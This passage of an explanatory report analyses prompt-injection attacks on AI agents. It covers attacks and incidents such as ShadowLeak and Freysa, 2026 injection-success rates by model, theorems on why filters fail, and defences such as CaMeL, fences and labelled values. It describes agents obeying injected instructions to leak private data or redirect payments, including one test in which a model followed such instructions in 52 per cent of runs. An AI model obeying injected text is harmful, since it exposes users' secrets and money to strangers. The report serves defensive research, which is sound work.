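Some attackers can avoid this risk. One poisoned web page may reach thousands of agents, so the attacker gets many attempts while each victim sees only one. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of obeying it, five will obey on average. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data out came from OpenAI's service, so the victim's browser and company might have no record of it. Sometimes nobody stops the attempts. In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa gave away $47,000 in cryptocurrency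 on the 482nd attempt, according to a source that Brodt and colleagues cite.

### How well agents resisted injection in 2026

Developers report the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of attacker was tested, so the table gives both. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card, and the Opus 4.8 figure comes from VentureBeat. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

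| Model and setting | Attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | adapts to the model, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, web browser, before safeguards | adapts to the model, 129 environments | 31.5% per attempt |
| Opus 5, web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
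| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% per query |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding and computer use | 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected, 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The two Opus 4.6 rows use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the setting. An agent can choose from more actions in a graphical interface than in a restricted coding environment.

The model itself may not account for all of the fall from 31.5 per cent to zero in the browser tests, because the first figure excludes Anthropic's extra safeguards. Anthropic says the attacker in its earlier browser tests tried and combined many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Such an attacker is good at exploiting known weaknesses but may miss a new approach.

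The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ for a similar reason. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the 0.21 per cent partly measures resistance to an attacker Astra was trained against. The 1,810 attacks came from outside OpenAI, in competitions that Gray Swan held in early 2026, and succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra came out months after those competitions, so nobody wrote the attacks for it, and someone who studied it could probably succeed more than 8.5 per cent of the time. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent also comes from a Gray Swan test, though not necessarily with the same attacks.

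VentureBeat warns against ranking developers by such numbers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 for known attacks on one kind of input, and that score can't be compared with the success rate of an attacker who adapts.

Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts all failed. He thought that developers' training was making these attacks much harder, but still advised against using a model anywhere an injection could do irreversible damage. Even if the attempts were independent, an attack that works once in 2,000 tries would have a 5 per cent chance of failing 6,000 times in a row. The result is also weak evidence about more skilful attackers who didn't take part.

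### Whether more capable models are safer

There is evidence that a more capable model might be better at recognising an injection, but also that it might be better at carrying one out.

Results on recognising injected instructions depend more on who trained the model than on how capable it is. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, which discusses the competition Dziemian and colleagues analysed, reports that capability and resistance were weakly correlated at best. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition and also the most vulnerable. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, resistance rose with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Haiku (the smallest model), 1.0 per cent against Sonnet and 0.5 per cent against Opus.

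OpenAI's models don't follow this pattern as neatly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, compared with 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. GPT-5.5 also scored lower than GPT-5.4, at 0.963 compared with 0.998. More capable models are therefore not always more resistant, though developers have recently improved both together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes gains over Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use, and over the same period the attacks' success rate in Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent.

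*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports another improvement in resistance to indirect injection, in models that Anthropic calls its strongest yet at hacking. It also mentions a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which too readily accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Injected text can easily include such a claim.

Ravia thought that GPT-4's skill at following complex, loosely written instructions was critical to the EchoLeak attack. The attack on Bing Chat also needed a model that could hold a persuasive conversation without a script. More capable models make fewer mistakes in long procedures, and this should apply equally to injected ones.

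The formula a × rⁿ shows how the two effects can work against each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model accepts an injected text half the time and then gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. A newer model accepts the text only 10 per cent of the time but then gets each step right 99 per cent of the time.

| | One step | Twenty steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 45% | 6% |
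| Newer model | 10% | 8% |

The newer model is much safer against a single command but slightly more likely to complete a long program. Most published tests give only one success rate per attack, which combines acceptance and execution.

One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to separating them. It placed agents near a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. Astra is the more capable model, so its better result in this test came from refusing to act on the instructions rather than from being unable to carry them out.

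## Which defences the theory favours, and what they cost

A program normally can't detect that it has entered a weird state. Dullien therefore prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program at once, whatever the attacker planned to do there. He compares a defence that blocks a single method of attack to a ban on one idiom in a programming language. Unless the idiom is essential, an attacker can find another way to get the same effect and reuse that workaround in every later attack on the same target.

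### Banning an idiom or catching a weird state

Dullien gives the stack cookie as an example of the better kind of defence. The compiler places an unpredictable number in memory just before a function's return address, and the program checks the number before it uses the address. An overlong input has to overwrite the number to reach the address, so the check catches the overflow wherever the attacker wanted to send the program. By contrast, the protections that relied on attackers using return instructions blocked only one technique, and attackers soon managed without it. Blocking a technique raises only F, the one-off effort of finding a method, so it adds little effort per goal for an attacker with many goals.

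For language models, a filter that looks for known attack phrases is a ban on idioms. A filter that is itself a trained model recognises more wordings, but its coverage still depends on its training examples, and attackers who adapted to a dozen published defences broke most of them. Refusal training is harder to classify. Its effect extends to wordings outside the training data, and the newest models resist most of the injections in published tests. But nobody can state exactly which inputs the training covers, as one can for a stack cookie, so an untried idiom may still work against a model that tests well.

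A role probe might come closer to a stack cookie. The agent could stop whenever the probe indicates that the model is treating text from a web page as the user's words, regardless of how the attacker phrased it. However, the probe only gives an estimate. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a few attacks succeeded even in the group with the least role confusion, and an attacker who knew about the probe could look for text that misleads it.

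A defender can also accept that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and ensure that this can do little harm. Dullien's flat array is secure in the same way.

### Why a filter can't always predict the model

A filter that reads prompts has to judge what the model will do with them. If a prompt can be a program, the filter has to predict what a program will do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) connected this problem to Rice's theorem. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as behaving like malware, rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

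The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects whatever it can't verify. A provider could allow only inputs and outputs from an approved list, for example, but the model would then be much less useful.

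Glukhov and colleagues have another result for filters that judge a model's output, and this one holds even if the output has a maximum length. They assume the model can rewrite its output in any way it is told to, and the reader may know how to reverse a rewriting that the filter's designer has never seen. They also require the filter to treat two texts alike if the reader can turn one into the other. Any harmless text might then stand for a harmful one, so the filter must permit everything or nothing. This standard is very demanding because the filter must account for every private code a reader might have.

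A later theorem assumes a limit on the filter's time instead. Suppose a prompt asks a model to add up a long column of numbers, then summarise one report if the total is odd and another if it is even. A filter without enough time to do the addition can't tell which report the model will summarise. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use this kind of time advantage in a proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

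The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a long computation to solve. In the best-known design, the solver squares a number over and over. The design relies on the belief that nobody can finish sooner by doing the steps in parallel.

Ball and colleagues also prove limits for slower prompt filters, though only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a key. For output filters, they describe situations in which a filter fails even if it has more time than the model, because the harm itself is hard to recognise.

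They concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and commercial models need not resemble it. So a filter can still stop many real attacks and raise F, as the commercial safeguards AISI tested did. But no fast filter is guaranteed to work for every model. The main theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Such a filter takes about as much compute to run as the model does, though, and someone must also make sure it is safe.

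### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", develops this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and calls the tools. It stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, tagged with where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy.

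Suppose Alice asks her assistant to answer a stranger's email using her private notes. The plan has four steps: read the notes, read the email, ask the quarantined model for a reply, and send it. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anything read the email. The instruction can still affect the wording of the reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses this task to show that the separation isn't enough by itself, because the quarantined model could copy the notes into the reply.

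The notes are tagged private, so anything the quarantined model computes from them is tagged private too, and the interpreter blocks it from being sent to a stranger. But a legitimate reply that uses the notes also carries the private tag, so the interpreter blocks that as well.

Reports disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness in practice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and injections for testing agents, CaMeL stops nearly all injections with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness there "comparatively modest". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a much larger loss when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each.

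| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Injections that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The totals in the last column differ because some runs didn't finish. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way, but the pattern is clear. Without the checks, the separation stopped nearly every injection. Turning the checks on stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The reports may therefore disagree partly because some had the checks on and others didn't.

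The separation does so well partly because, in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the injection needs a tool call or file access that the plan would never contain. Two such attacks succeeded anyway, one on each model, in a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which had never seen the file, wrote a plan that looped through it and matched each instruction to a tool. This kept the separation intact but made the plan an interpreter for whatever the file contained.

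Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a secret determines which of two branches the plan takes, the interpreter updates the tags only for the branch it executes. A variable that the plan leaves unchanged can then reveal the secret while still tagged as public. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security, because some Python features complicate such checks.

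### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol's own approach compares what an attacker learns through an injection with what the attacker could have learned without it. Suppose an assistant sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who uses an injection to get the calendar gains nothing, because an ordinary request would have worked too. But the injection causes a leak if it gets a password reset code that no ordinary email could have obtained.

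To make this exact, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. The agent is relatively secure if the following holds for every such pair:

if some attacker input to the agent distinguishes s₁ from s₂, then some attacker input to the reference agent does too.

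A component called the monitor approves or refuses every tool call. Dongol's fence is a monitor that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. In his main example, Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the agent also happens to look up her account number.

| Event | Without the fence | With the fence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent looks up the account number | it is now in memory | it is now in memory |
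| The agent reads the email, which contains an injection | all tools stay available | the monitor withdraws the tool for fetching web pages |
| The model obeys the injection | the agent fetches a web address that contains the number | the monitor refuses, and the attacker sees nothing |
| The plan continues | Alice gets her summary | Alice gets her summary |

The fence theorem states that this makes every plan relatively secure, however the attacker words the injection. It relies on several conditions:

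- The fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and nothing gives these tools back.
- Each injection makes a single tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the private data or on the monitor's refusals.
- The attacker can see the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls.
- A trusted program carries out the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.

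The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent on the same inputs. When the agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it. Nothing visible happens, so the reference agent can wait. The two agents take all other steps together, and the attacker sees the same messages from both. The theorem, which has been checked in the proof assistant Isabelle, covers runs that end. Dongol extends it to endless runs, provided the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

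Dullien prefers this kind of defence because it doesn't depend on how the attacker programs the machine. By contrast, spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, is secure in Dongol's theory only if one assumes that the model respects the marks. The theory lets the attacker choose how the model behaves, and for any marking there is a possible model that obeys marked text just as another model obeys unmarked text.

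Small changes can undermine a fence. If the agent reads the email before it withdraws the tools, an injected call can run in between. If the agent gets its tools back for each new request while an old email is still in its context window, instructions in that email can take effect. Clearing the context before returning the tools prevents this, but an agent with long-term memory may load the attacker's text again, so the monitor must treat that memory as untrusted too.

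### Where injected programs escape the fence

An injected program can leak a secret without making any tool calls of its own. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a secret, reads a stranger's email, and sends the email's text back to the stranger. The fence removes the web tool but has to leave the sending tool, because the plan uses it. The injected program copies the secret into the variable that held the email, and the plan then sends the secret to the stranger.

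A defence that blocks only calls outside the plan does not stop this attack, because the call that leaks the secret is part of the plan. Hu and colleagues' data-oriented attacks work the same way.

Dongol proposes running the injected program in a sandbox, on a copy of the memory that the agent discards afterwards. This defence must also block further reading from untrusted sources. Otherwise the program could open one of two web pages depending on a secret, and whoever ran the pages could see which one it opened. With both restrictions, Dongol proves relative security for injected programs of any length, even if they start further programs.

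These theorems don't cover many of the agents that attackers target today. In those agents, the model chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, so there is no fixed plan to define a reference agent from. The theorems also cover only leaks, so an injection that deletes a file without revealing anything doesn't count as a failure.

### LLMbda: labels on every value

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on one arrangement of models and plans, so they designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda has a label such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything the program computes from a value inherits that value's label. The conversation with the model has a label too, so once the model has read an untrusted web page, everything it writes in that conversation is labelled untrusted. To avoid this, a program can query the model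 in a separate copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

The language satisfies a form of noninterference, which means that inputs an observer isn't allowed to see have no effect on the outputs that the observer can see. Because a model's replies are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in the hidden inputs, and let μ(x) and ν(x) be their chances of ending with the visible outcome x. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every x

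μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x).

If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be identical. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing, where the difference is half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)| over all visible outcomes x. A run that LLMbda blocks counts as unfinished. For example, if one run fails to finish 10 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the difference is at most 0.15.

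Garby and colleagues checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean. It holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. A stranger's text can therefore affect only those of the agent's outputs that are labelled untrusted, so it cannot affect a payment tool that accepts only trusted values.

This rule, applied strictly, would also prevent the agent from paying a bill described in a file. LLMbda therefore lets a program endorse a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. A carefully written program endorses only a choice from a short list. If the agent sorts an email into one of eight categories and endorses the category, the sender controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what follows. Another theorem shows that endorsement can never weaken the protection of secrets.

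Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the same banking tasks. Randori first tests its plan in a simulated world, so that error messages from real, untrusted data can't influence the plan. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment based on a file that the attacker had altered. The plan had marked the file's contents as trusted. The theorem about secrets still held, but it didn't prevent these attacks because they targeted the user's money.

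When the researchers removed endorsement, this attack failed, but the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

### Simpler languages for agents

One defence from language-theoretic security is to restrict the language in which agents communicate. At the LangSec workshop in May 2026, Hugo O'Connor presented CBCL, a language for messages between agents. Its messages must form a deterministic context-free language. Such languages allow messages nested inside other messages, but a simple program with a stack can still check each message in a single pass without guessing. Agents can extend CBCL by sending each other new dialects, which must stay within the same class. The proof assistant Lean has checked three safety rules for dialect definitions, which prevent unlimited expansion, enforce declared resource limits and protect the core vocabulary.

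Sassaman and colleagues advise keeping input formats simple enough to check. This stops attackers from exploiting parser errors and prevents the message format from growing into a general programming language. But checking a message against a grammar shows only whether it is well formed. A well-formed request to pay the wrong person would still pass, and an attacker can put an injection in any field of ordinary English that a model reads.

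Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest adding formal rules about what tools may do, such as a rule that a database tool never deletes data. If such rules are too hard to enforce, the agent can work on a temporary copy of the database. Rules like these limit the effects of injected text, much as the fence does, and don't require anyone to interpret the text.

### What a useful assistant has to let in

These defences block more useful work when a task requires untrusted text to influence more of what the agent does. An email summariser loses nothing if a fence withdraws its web tool, because its plan never uses that tool. But if Alice asks an agent to deal with the problems reported on her software project, the agent has to act on what strangers have written. In Dongol's model of a real attack on such an agent, the fence blocks the theft of private data, but it would also block the code changes that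 Alice wanted the agent to propose.

Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same fence and fails at the same task. A monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure by this measure, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

CaMeL has a similar difficulty. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that no planner can write the steps in advance if they are in the untrusted text. The agent must then refuse the task, let the planner read the text, or write a plan that interprets it, as CaMeL did with the instruction file.

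The altered payment file is even harder to defend against, because the user did want the agent to pay whoever the file named, and the attacker changed only the name. Labels can show that the name came from an untrusted file, but not whether it is correct. Garby and colleagues note that the designers of CaMeL excluded this case from the threats it was meant to stop.

One defence is to ask the user for approval, provided that the request is specific enough. In Dongol's model, if Alice approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected call can use up her approval before her own reply is sent. If she approves the exact text of the reply, nothing else can be sent, although an attacker who can time the message may still learn whether a secret matches that text. Her assistant can then answer strangers' emails, but she has to read every reply first.
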